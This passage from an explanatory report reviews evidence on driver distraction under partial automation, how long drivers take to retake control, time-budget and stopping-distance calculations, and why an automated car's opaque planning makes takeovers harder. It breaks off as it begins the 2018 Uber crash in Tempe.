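An experiment in Ontario, Canada, avoids this problem. Participants drove a 2022 Tesla Model 3 along Highway 401 for about 80 minutes in total, in either manual or Level 2 mode. As autoevolution reported, they looked at the touchscreen more often in Level 2 mode, and for longer each time. Their mental workload did not change, judging by the Detection Response Task and measurements such as heart rate and pupil size.

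A driver looking at a touchscreen is not always distracted. The screen in a Model 3 shows the car's speed and its picture of the surrounding traffic, as well as music and messages, so the driver might be checking what the automation is doing. Even then, the driver is not looking at the road and would miss an obstacle that the car has also failed to detect.

Pnina Gershon, one of the MIT researchers on the Volvo trials, raises the same difficulty in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). She argues that researchers can no longer learn enough from the length of a glance, and need to know what a driver is looking at, why, and how quickly the driver can recover. She also describes "check behaviors", such as a brief look at the road that satisfies the car's monitoring system without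 restoring the driver's attention. A glance study would count these as time spent watching the road.

### Experienced drivers and newcomers

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed two naturalistic studies of Level 2 cars and found opposite patterns. According to a summary by their employer, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, drivers with prior experience of such systems were almost twice as likely to do something distracting when the systems were active.

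Drivers in the other group were more likely to do other tasks and take their eyes off the road in manual driving than with the systems on, according to a 2019 fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring association AAA. The foundation suggests that they may not have trusted the automation. The experienced drivers sped less often with the systems on, in 11% of the sampled periods compared with 17.5% when the systems were available but off. The other group sped more often with them on.

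This resembles the change in Volvo groups A and B, where drivers were careful at first and less careful later. A short study of people new to a system could therefore find no loss of attention, or even an improvement, and still be weak evidence of how they will drive a year later. However, the Virginia Tech result compares different people, and the experienced drivers may differ in other ways. Some may have bought a car with the system because they wanted to do less of the driving.

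### Studies that find little or no loss

The strongest evidence against a general loss of attention comes from experiments on public roads. In one, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) tested drivers with the Detection Response Task, had them use Level 2 cars in everyday driving, and then repeated the test. Workload was higher with the automation on than off. The foundation suggests in its summary that drivers may therefore pay more attention to their surroundings under partial automation than when driving manually.

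If people stopped paying attention simply because the car was doing most of the driving, automation should have reduced their workload. Reagan and colleagues cite similar work by McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks and found a higher workload with automation than without. The retest makes it harder to attribute the result to drivers being new to the system. Their workload with automation did fall between the two tests on a simple stretch of interstate, but not on a more complex one.

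An earlier experiment suggests the same. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* reports on 71 drivers from two age groups who drove four Level 2 cars from 2018 and 2019 on two roads, with and without the automation. The foundation describes their interactions with the technology as safe.

These findings deserve weight, but a test drive differs from a commute. People who know someone is assessing their driving are unlikely to pick up a phone. Having to press a button every few seconds during the test may also keep them alert. A higher workload is also hard to interpret, because the driver might be watching the road more closely or might be working out what the car is about to do.

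Both kinds of study can therefore be right. Drivers may find supervising the automation at least as demanding as driving when they have to do it. Some stop supervising and do something else when they are left to themselves on a familiar motorway.

### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

The largest recent dataset comes from Tesla. Its *Article 39* presents the evidence the company assembled to win European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), including three measures of driver attention.

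The first covers 513 million lane changes made by the system in North America in October, November and early December 2025. In the 7 seconds before the lane change, the car issued a warning about the driver's attention in 2.5% of cases and an instruction to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla concludes that drivers remain highly attentive.

The percentage is small, but it amounts to about 13 million lane changes shortly after a warning. It includes only inattention that the car detected, and Tesla gives no comparable figure for manual driving. The data don't cover long stretches without a lane change, where we would expect attention to be worst based on vigilance research.

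For the second measure, Tesla used the cabin camera to record where drivers looked during the 5 seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before a move to the right, 91.8% of drivers made at least one relevant check with Full Self-Driving on, compared with 81.4% in manual driving. Before a move to the left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. Tesla calls this strong evidence against overreliance.

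But these were Tesla's own trained drivers in engineering vehicles. The company says demonstration drives with untrained people gave consistent results, but it doesn't include the figures. It also counted a look at the car's screen as a relevant check, along with looks at the mirrors and side windows. The results show that trained test drivers can keep checking while the car steers, but not whether ordinary owners do so after six months.

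The third measure is fatigue. On North American highways, Tesla's monitoring system detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving on and 1.34 in manual driving. If this difference is real, it would be an important benefit, since drowsy drivers are dangerous in any car. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for time of day, traffic or weather. If owners drive by hand more often late at night, that alone will raise the figure for manual driving.

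Tesla has a commercial interest in these results and acknowledges that they are observational. Still, they are among the few figures on how attentive drivers are while using a current system.

### Small samples, old cars and visible cameras

Independent studies rarely have both a large sample and detailed information on attention. The Volvo analysis covers 29 people, so a single driver can dominate a result. One person in group C, who sometimes steered with a leg, accounted for 87% of the hands-off driving that the analysts recorded with cruise control on in the second fortnight. Most participants were also middle-aged and highly educated.

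Larger studies have other limits. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) studied 120 drivers who each borrowed a car for four weeks, which may be too short to show how owners behave. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The clips include road video and steering and pedal data, but no view of the driver, so they cannot show whether the driver was looking ahead before taking over.

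The cars are also getting old. The 2017 Volvo judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, while many newer cars track the driver's face with a camera. Better monitoring might reduce distraction, and smoother driving might increase it, so the old figures could be too high or too low for current cars. Reagan and colleagues describe their data as a benchmark for a less refined version of the technology. But IIHS has not changed its general view. Jessica Jermakian, who leads its vehicle research, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work—And Which Don't* that people are more likely to be distracted when using cruise control with lane centring.

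The volunteers in these studies know that a camera is filming them. This probably makes them behave better, at least at first, so the true amount of distraction may be higher in both modes. In group A, the odds of manipulating a phone during manual driving, with Pilot Assist off, were about four times as high in the second fortnight as in the first. Part of the change over the month may therefore reflect drivers getting used to the camera and the borrowed car.

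### Does the automation cause the inattention?

Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so even a perfect measurement of distraction would not show how much of it the system causes. For example, someone who wants to answer a message may turn on Pilot Assist first.

Suppose a driver spends 6 minutes of a one-hour trip on the phone, which is 10% of the time. If the car has partial automation, the driver might turn it on for 20 minutes and use the phone only then. Researchers would find this driver on the phone for 30% of the assisted time and 0% of the manual time, even though the total is still 6 minutes. The driver has moved the phone use to the assisted minutes without increasing it. The trip may even be safer, if the car handles those minutes better than a distracted person would.

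If drivers were only moving their distractions in this way, they should have become less distracted in manual driving as they learned to use the system. Distraction during manual driving fell in group B but rose in groups A and C. The rise counts against the simplest version of the explanation but does not rule it out, because drivers getting used to the cameras could have hidden a shift.

The type of road can also distort comparisons between assisted and manual driving. A Virginia Tech Transportation Institute analysis of 47 cars found that drivers used Level 2 features mostly on motorways, for an average of 7.2 minutes of a 22.8-minute trip. Motorway driving is easier than town driving and leaves more room for other tasks, so comparing assisted driving with all manual driving would be unfair. Reagan and colleagues avoided this by studying only motorway driving, but drivers may still have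 preferred to use Pilot Assist in light traffic. However, the Virginia Tech analysis found that drivers used the features at much the same times of day as they drove in general.

A change in who used the system could also explain the increase over the month in groups A and B. People used automation less in the second fortnight than in the first, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that some cautious drivers tried the system and gave up on it. If so, the drivers who kept using it were the more relaxed ones, and average distraction with Pilot Assist would rise even if no individual driver changed.

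Experiments with set stretches of manual and assisted driving are better evidence of cause, because the drivers do not choose when to use the system. The Ontario experiment suggests that Level 2 driving leads people to look away from the road more. The AAA Foundation's experiments suggest that it does not reduce drivers' mental effort. None of these experiments shows how much more people use their phones on an ordinary commute with the system on.

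A larger study may help answer that. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with Virginia Tech that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars, each followed for up to 18 months. The researchers will compare driving with the system on and with it available but off. They also plan to test whether people switch it on when they are getting drowsy or about to do something distracting. The foundation has not yet posted any results.

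## How long does a driver need to take back control?

In experiments on Level 3 driving, people typically start to brake or steer two or three seconds after the car asks them to take over. Some take more than twice as long, and all of them then need more time to stop the car or steer around the hazard. Nearly all of these experiments used driving simulators, and most used an alarm, which a Level 2 driver may not get.

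### Hands return before understanding

Suppose a Level 3 driver is reading on a tablet when the car issues a takeover request. The driver has to complete six steps:

1. Notice the request.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Put the tablet down and take hold of the wheel.
4. Work out where the hazard is and who is in the next lane.
5. Decide whether to brake or steer.
6. Press the pedal or turn the wheel.

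The steps overlap because a driver can look up while putting the tablet down. In experiments of this kind, drivers usually look at the road within about a second and touch the wheel within about two. The takeover time ends with the first deliberate input, which comes a little later.

Taking hold of the wheel is largely a reflex and requires almost no knowledge of the traffic. The time this takes depends mainly on where the driver's hands are and what they are holding. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request.

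Drivers learn from a takeover request only that they have to drive. To understand the scene, they have to look ahead, in the mirrors and over a shoulder. A single glance at a mirror may reveal a car but not how fast it is approaching. Drivers can therefore have both hands on the wheel before they know what to do with it, and some start to steer without checking whether the next lane is free.

### Five seconds or seven

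*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports a widely cited simulator experiment on what drivers do with a little more time. The participants were 32 BMW employees, with an average age of about 28. Their simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h, and the researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. This setup corresponds to Level 3. The participants did a visual search task on a screen, which was handheld for half of them and in the centre console for the other half.

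After about 14 minutes, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed two crashed vehicles. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half of the participants had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. The middle lane was free, but they could not know that without looking. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no alarm. The analysis covers 28 people who used the automation and 13 who drove manually.

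| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Time left to manoeuvre | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The takeover times in the table come from Liang and colleagues' review. Peak acceleration combines braking and swerving, and a high value means the driver used much of the tyres' grip. Drivers given 2 extra seconds took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

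Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers given less time to take over react faster but generally worse. Of the drivers given 5 seconds, three stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. This group also checked their mirrors and blind spot less than drivers given more time. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before moving into the middle lane, so drivers could have hit a car in their blind spot.

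The evidence that 5 seconds is worse than 7 is weak. The groups had only 15 and 13 people, and the difference in their peak accelerations could be due to chance. The comparison with manual driving is more convincing, since distracted drivers who had used the automation braked or swerved two to three times as hard as manual drivers, whether they had 5 seconds or 7. Manual drivers who had 5 seconds and no alarm acted after about 1.2 seconds on average, excluding one who moved before the hazard came into view.

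### Why one average is 2.72 seconds and another is 1.14

The most comprehensive set of takeover times comes from Zhang and colleagues, who combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Many studies tested several conditions, such as reading and not reading, which gave 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Because this figure is an average of averages, it gives little information about how much individual drivers differ.

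The longest takeover times come from situations where drivers didn't have to hurry. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues, the car counted down for 60 seconds before giving up control, and drivers waited about 20 seconds on average before taking over. At the other extreme, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds. Across the 520 averages, the mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Takeover time therefore reflects how long drivers choose to take as well as how fast they can do it. Zhang and colleagues found the same distinction between ability and motivation in earlier research on braking.

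Takeovers in manufacturers' test vehicles look much faster. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) examined how drivers of these vehicles respond when something goes wrong. According to Liang and colleagues, the data cover 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, which is close to the lower end, so most of the takeovers must have come from manufacturers with short times.

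Liang and colleagues see the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. That may partly explain it, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and realistic simulators. Zhang's data can't settle whether real cars differ from simulators, because only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Differences between the drivers probably explain more of the gap. A manufacturer's test drivers are employed to watch the road and step in when the car errs. They practise takeovers and are not supposed to have a tablet in their hands. The 1.14-second average is therefore a reasonable guide to what an attentive, practised supervisor can do, but it would be a poor guide to a Level 3 owner who is answering email or a Level 2 owner who has stopped watching the road.

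### What slows a takeover down

Comparing averages from different experiments can mislead, because the experiments differ in many ways at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same study that differed in only one way. The table shows the average change in takeover time.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
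| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

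*Five or fewer studies.

Secondary tasks slow drivers down most when they occupy the hands. A driver watching a film on a mounted screen takes about 0.3 seconds longer to take over, while one holding a phone or tablet takes more than a second longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if the car might need them urgently. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the handheld and the mounted screen, but their study had only 28 participants in total and could easily have missed one.

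Talking seems to delay a driver's takeover less than looking at or holding something. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues reproduce, young drivers on an empty road took over after 2.58 seconds with no other task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation.

Traffic made a bigger difference in the same experiment. Without the phone conversation, the young drivers needed 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, almost a second more than on the empty road. They had more vehicles to find and fewer safe ways out. Takeovers are therefore slower where a mistake is more likely to involve someone else.

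*Age* has no consistent effect. Körber and colleagues found little difference between younger and older drivers, but Li and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones. Zhang and colleagues compared six studies and found no clear pattern, even though the age groups were often decades apart. This is surprising, because reactions in simple tests slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, and by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Few studies have included people over 80.

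Drivers respond about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, so practice matters when interpreting all of these results. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the published times come from drivers who had just practiced taking over. An owner whose Level 3 car has not requested a takeover in months has had no such practice.

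The longer time budget at the top of the table differs from the other influences because it puts drivers under less pressure, so they sit up and check the mirrors before taking over. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care, and a short one may mean that the driver grabbed the wheel in alarm. Carmakers that try only to minimise takeover time could end up with worse takeovers.

### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

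Takeover times have a right-skewed distribution. No driver can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no comparable upper limit. Most drivers take about two or three seconds, but some take much longer, which pulls the average above the median.

Some drivers can take a very long time to retake control when they are in no hurry. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested takeovers in a simulator without an urgent hazard and recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, a range too wide for a single average to describe usefully. Drivers with a secondary task took much longer than those without one, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*.

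A rough calculation shows how much the tail matters in more urgent cases. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds. The distribution then looks like this:

| Share of drivers who have taken over | Time after the request |
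|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s |
| 60% | 2.7 s |
| 95% | 5.4 s |
| 99% | 7.4 s |

If a carmaker designed a Level 3 system around the average of 2.72 seconds, about four in ten drivers would respond later than the design assumes. One driver in 20 would need about twice the average or longer. The table is only an illustration and isn't suitable for setting a safety limit, because the slowest drivers may take more or less time than a lognormal curve predicts. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own data can't be used to decide which time budget is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

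Researchers also leave the worst responses out of the published averages, because a driver who never reacts has no takeover time. An experiment in which one participant in ten does nothing can therefore have the same mean takeover time as one in which everyone responds.

### The least time needed to stop

The car is still moving at full speed when the driver first brakes or steers. We can calculate the shortest time budget that lets a driver stop before reaching a stationary obstacle.

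Let *T* be the time budget, *t* the takeover time, *v* the speed and *a* the rate at which the car slows when braking. If the car would reach the obstacle in *T* seconds at its present speed, the obstacle is *vT* metres away. The car covers *vt* metres before the driver brakes and another *v*²/(2*a*) metres while stopping. To stop in time, the driver needs

*vT* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Dividing by *v* gives the least time budget:

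*T* = *t* + *v*/(2*a*).

At 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), with hard braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road, the last term is about 2.1 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds then needs a time budget of about 4.8 seconds, and one who takes 6 seconds needs about 8.1 seconds.

| Speed and braking | Takeover after 1.14 s | Takeover after 2.72 s | Takeover after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
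| 60 km/h, 8 m/s² | 2.2 s | 3.8 s | 7.0 s |
| 100 km/h, 8 m/s² | 2.9 s | 4.5 s | 7.7 s |
| 120 km/h, 8 m/s² | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 8.1 s |
| 120 km/h, 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 5.3 s | 6.9 s | 10.2 s |

If the warning comes only 2 seconds before the obstacle at 120 km/h, the car is 67 metres away and needs 69 metres to stop. Even a driver who braked hard at the instant of the warning would hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h. A driver who responds after 1.14 seconds, like the average test driver, would hit it at about 92 km/h. The driver who takes 2.72 seconds would hit it at 120 km/h, before touching the brake.

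A driver who takes 1.14 seconds to respond to a 2-second warning can stop in time only from about 50 km/h or less. At motorway speed, an alert just before impact, of the kind NHTSA described in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, therefore does little to help a driver who was not already watching the road.

The formula assumes that the car reaches full braking at once. If braking takes half a second to build up evenly, the driver needs about a quarter of a second more warning. Many drivers also never brake as hard as 8 m/s². Wang and Zhou examined recordings of takeovers from Level 2 driving in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. The typical peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers braked harder than 5 m/s², though some of the others may not have needed to. At 5 m/s², a driver at 120 km/h with an average takeover time would need 6.1 seconds of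 warning to stop for a stationary obstacle, instead of 4.8.

Other assumptions make the requirement too strict for some situations. If the vehicle ahead is still moving, the driver only has to slow to its speed. For an average takeover, a car at 120 km/h closing on a lorry at 80 km/h needs to issue the request about 3.4 seconds before the point of contact. Some Level 3 cars also start to slow down when they issue the request, which gives the driver more time. At high speed, steering into the next lane can take less room than stopping, but this helps only if the lane is free, and a driver who has been reading needs some of the available time to check.

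### Between 5 and 15 seconds

Researchers have suggested time budgets for Level 3 takeovers that range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments with their recommendations. Mok and colleagues tested 2, 5 and 8 seconds at 72 km/h and suggested 5. Wu and colleagues tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and suggested 15. Studies of distracted drivers have commonly used 7 seconds. Gold and colleagues found that drivers with 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation, and Eriksson and Stanton doubted that this much time would be enough for most drivers on a real road.

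The recommendations differ partly because the experiments used different speeds, tasks and hazards. The researchers also disagreed about what counts as a good takeover. Some looked at collisions, some at how smoothly drivers steered, and others at how comfortable drivers felt.

The range also depends on which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better without establishing that it is long enough.

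Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the suggested budgets and found that drivers had about 6 seconds left on average after their first input. According to the stopping formula, hard braking from 120 km/h needs only about 2 of those seconds. The remaining 4 seconds or so allow for slow responses, gentler braking and a look in the mirrors. Drivers with less time may still avoid a crash, but they are more likely to have to brake or swerve hard.

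Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve with longer warnings up to a point, then slowly get worse. Drivers who see no hazard may take a very early request for a false alarm, and some may then decide not to respond. Tanshi and Söffker judged a 7-second warning suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

The evidence that very long warning times make takeovers worse is much weaker than the evidence that short ones are dangerous. Liang and colleagues propose their curve as a hypothesis and call for experiments to measure it. Even by their account, takeovers with very long warning times stay safe, and mostly comfort and efficiency suffer. Wan and Wu tested warning times from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

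An early request can cause harm if drivers learn to ignore it, and that risk is worth testing over weeks of use. But it is a weak reason to give a distracted driver 5 seconds when the car could have given 10. Liang and colleagues themselves would prefer the car to adjust the time budget to the driver and the situation instead of using a fixed number.

### What changes when the driver is in a real car

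Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers in a simulator may take over more slowly than they would on a road, because they know they can't get hurt. Other features of the experiments probably make them faster. Participants know that researchers have invited them for a reason, they often practise the takeover beforehand, and they seldom use the automation for more than an hour before they have to take over.

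These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. Zhang and colleagues argue that simulators can show the direction of an effect even if the number of seconds is wrong. So it is reasonable to conclude that holding a phone delays a Level 3 takeover on the road as well, but it is much less certain that the delay is 1.33 seconds.

Level 3 experiments are a weaker guide to Level 2 cars, because a Level 2 driver may have to notice the problem without help. In the Level 2 experiments that Zhang and colleagues included, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Their statistical model also predicts faster takeovers at Level 2 when the other recorded conditions are the same.

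Ordinary Level 2 drivers may not respond faster. Participants in the Level 2 experiments had usually been told to monitor the road, an instruction real drivers sometimes disregard, and were less likely to have another task. Also, only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions without a takeover request, in which researchers started timing when the hazard appeared. Within individual studies, drivers took 0.58 seconds longer on average when the car gave no request.

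Even that figure is probably too low for silent failures, because it covers only drivers who responded. About half of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments neither braked nor steered, so an average takeover time would not have included them.

The stopping formula applies to a silent failure if *T* starts when the hazard becomes visible and *t* includes the time needed to notice it. In the Volvo experiments, drivers at about 70 km/h had 3 seconds. Hard braking accounts for 1.2 of those, which leaves 1.8 seconds to notice the object, realise that the car will not react, and start braking. Drivers with high trust in the car typically began to steer about 1.9 seconds after the object came into view. By then they could no longer stop in time, but they could still steer around it.

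### Takeovers on real roads without a request

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW experiment near Phoenix, Arizona, that shows how quickly attentive drivers can respond. Twenty people drove on a highway at about 65 to 70 mph (105 to 113 km/h) with their hands off the wheel. Twice during the drive, a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, first with an urgent warning and then with no alert.

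The 18 drivers whose videos the researchers could analyse put their hands on the wheel or started to steer between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the car began to drift. They were significantly slower without the warning. The drift without a warning always came second, after the drivers had already experienced a drift, so a warning may help more than the experiment showed.

The drivers began to steer almost as soon as their hands touched the wheel. They had been watching the road, so they already knew where the lane was and which way to turn. A driver who has been reading, by contrast, takes hold of the wheel before understanding the scene. All 18 drivers brought the car back, although several crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and the safety driver helped steady the car after some strong reactions.

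The experiment shows that a watchful driver can correct a sudden drift within about a second and a half. The researchers triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive, the traffic was light and there was room on the shoulder, so the experiment does not measure how long a driver looking at a phone would take. The researchers work for BMW, which had an interest in showing that drivers can control such errors. A drift is also easier to recognise than a failure to brake, because the driver can feel the car move.

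Data from ordinary Level 2 driving give a broader view of takeovers, but they can't show how long a driver needs to take over. Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 takeovers that occurred while drivers were keeping their lane or following another vehicle. About two thirds of the clips in their full collection come from cars with factory-fitted systems, and the rest from cars running the add-on software openpilot. Most of the takeovers had no request to time from, so the researchers measured everything from the moment the automation switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before that moment, usually by less than a tenth of a second. In many cases the driver's own input switched the system off.

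The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next 5 seconds than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control, because the brakes needed time to reduce the speed difference.

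The researchers also examined 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video showed the vehicle, but the car's recorded data omitted it, showed it late or did not match the video. The recordings do not show which part of the system was at fault, and the driver would have had little way of knowing anything was wrong until the car failed to slow down.

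## Why is a takeover harder when the driver cannot see the car's plan?

A driver who looks up can see a stopped lorry ahead, but usually can't see what the car will do about it. The software may be about to brake or may have no plan to brake, and for a second or two both cases look the same to the driver. Planning is opaque when the driver cannot see the car's intended actions, reasons and confidence in time to act on them. Most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments had a simple form of this problem. They saw the object but wrongly expected the car to deal with it.

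### How a planner picks a path

Several times a second, a typical planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, each with its own speed. It discards those the car can't physically follow and scores the rest, often by adding up penalties for factors such as collision risk, harsh manoeuvres and delay. It then sends the path with the lowest total to the control software and starts again with fresh data.

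The table shows invented scores for a car whose lane is closed ahead.

| Candidate path | Collision risk | Discomfort | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, if the software has detected the closure | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stay in lane, if the software has missed the closure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Move to the left lane | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Moving left scores highest, 8 points ahead of braking, if the software has detected the closure, but staying in lane scores highest, 8 points ahead of moving left, if the software has missed it. Because the margin is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell that staying in lane ends at a barrier. The planner compares paths within the scene generated by the perception software and can't check that scene against the road.

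A planner can also choose badly when the car perceives the road correctly. If its designers set the penalty for delay too high, the car may stay in the closing lane to pass slower traffic and merge only at the last moment. The driver may then have to take over in a situation they would never have got into themselves, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

### What the software could tell the driver

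*Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a shift from separate perception, prediction and planning modules to end-to-end networks, which learn all the steps together. Nvidia says end-to-end training improves performance overall but remains fragile in rare, dangerous situations. Some end-to-end planners also score candidate paths, and *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes research that improves driving by selecting better paths from such a planner.

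The two designs differ in what they could show a driver:

| | Separate modules | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Intended path | Available | Available |
| Reason | Partly available, from the detected objects, their predicted paths and the penalties | Not directly available, unless engineers train the network to produce one |
| Confidence | The probabilities attached to each object, or the gap between scores | The spread between several paths generated for the same scene |

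The car's intended path is easier to show the driver than its reasons for choosing it, because every planner has to produce a path. A modular planner's penalties explain its choice exactly, but a driver can't read a table of them at motorway speed. An end-to-end network can have an extra output that draws the surrounding cars on a screen, but the network might not use that output when it produces the path.

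Confidence is the least reliable of the three. As the invented scores show, a planner can score one path well above the others because it has missed something. Several generated paths can also be similar and all be wrong.

Current displays rarely show more than the car's intended path, and drivers have to look away from the road to check it on the centre screen.

### Why a bad plan raises no alarm

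Software can detect many sensor faults by itself. A routine check catches a camera that stops sending images or a radar that returns impossible readings. The car can then alert the driver, who may have little time but knows that something is wrong.

A bad plan can pass all of the car's own checks. The sensors work, the computer runs normally, and the planner finds a path with a good score, so nothing triggers a takeover request, even at Level 3. At Level 2, the driver sees the car driving smoothly, just as it does when everything is fine.

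A plan can also remove some of the driver's safe options before anyone notices a problem. If the car has spent the last half minute overtaking a line of lorries, it may be in the wrong lane, at a higher speed and with no gap to move into when the driver takes over. A radar failure on an open road, by contrast, leaves the car's lane, speed and surrounding space unchanged.

### A closed lane at 8, 5 and 2 seconds

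A lane change has a minimum duration, because tyres can push a car sideways only so hard. Suppose the next lane is *d* = 3.5 metres to the side and the driver steers hard enough for a lateral acceleration of *a* = 4 m/s². The quickest way across is to accelerate sideways for half of the time and slow the sideways movement for the other half, so that the car ends up straight in its new lane. Each half covers *d*/2 = ½*a*(*T*/2)², which gives a total time of

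*T* = 2√(*d*/*a*) = 2√(3.5/4) ≈ 1.9 s.

This is the minimum time, counted from the driver's first steering input. Real steering takes time to build up, and most people would find this manoeuvre violent. An ordinary lane change takes several seconds.

For example, a Level 3 car might approach a closed lane at 100 km/h with a driver who needs the average 2.72 seconds to take over.

| Takeover request before the closure | Distance | Time left once the driver acts | What the driver can still do |
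|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 222 m | 5.3 s | Check the mirrors and change lanes, or stop with moderate braking of 2.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 139 m | 2.3 s | Swerve into the next lane if it is free, or stop with hard braking of about 6 m/s² |
| 2 s | 56 m | None | Nothing, because the car reaches the closure before the driver acts |

With 5 seconds' warning, a driver who swerves has about 0.4 seconds to spare, which is too little to check the blind spot and then wait for a car there to pass. With 2 seconds, the driver would have to act almost as soon as the request came.

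The planner's earlier choices can make each of these cases worse. Suppose it has chosen 120 km/h instead of 100, and the takeover request comes at the same place, 139 metres from the closure. At 100 km/h, the average driver can stop with about 15 metres to spare by braking at 8 m/s². At 120 km/h, the same driver braking equally hard hits the closure at about 66 km/h, and the 1.4 seconds left after the takeover are too short for a lane change. If the planner has also put the car beside a lorry, the driver cannot change lanes at either speed until the car has dropped back.

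A Level 2 driver may get no takeover request, but an attentive one could see the cones 8 seconds ahead. However, the car may be about to merge by itself. A driver who waits 3 seconds for it to do so has only 5 seconds left, and one who waits 6 seconds has 2. Seeing the plan could help most here. If the display showed the intended path running straight through the cones, the driver would have a reason to act while there was still time for an ordinary lane change.

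### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a system it designed to do all the driving on set routes, but an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and step in. The operator's role was therefore close to that of a Level 2 driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's record of the final seconds before the crash.

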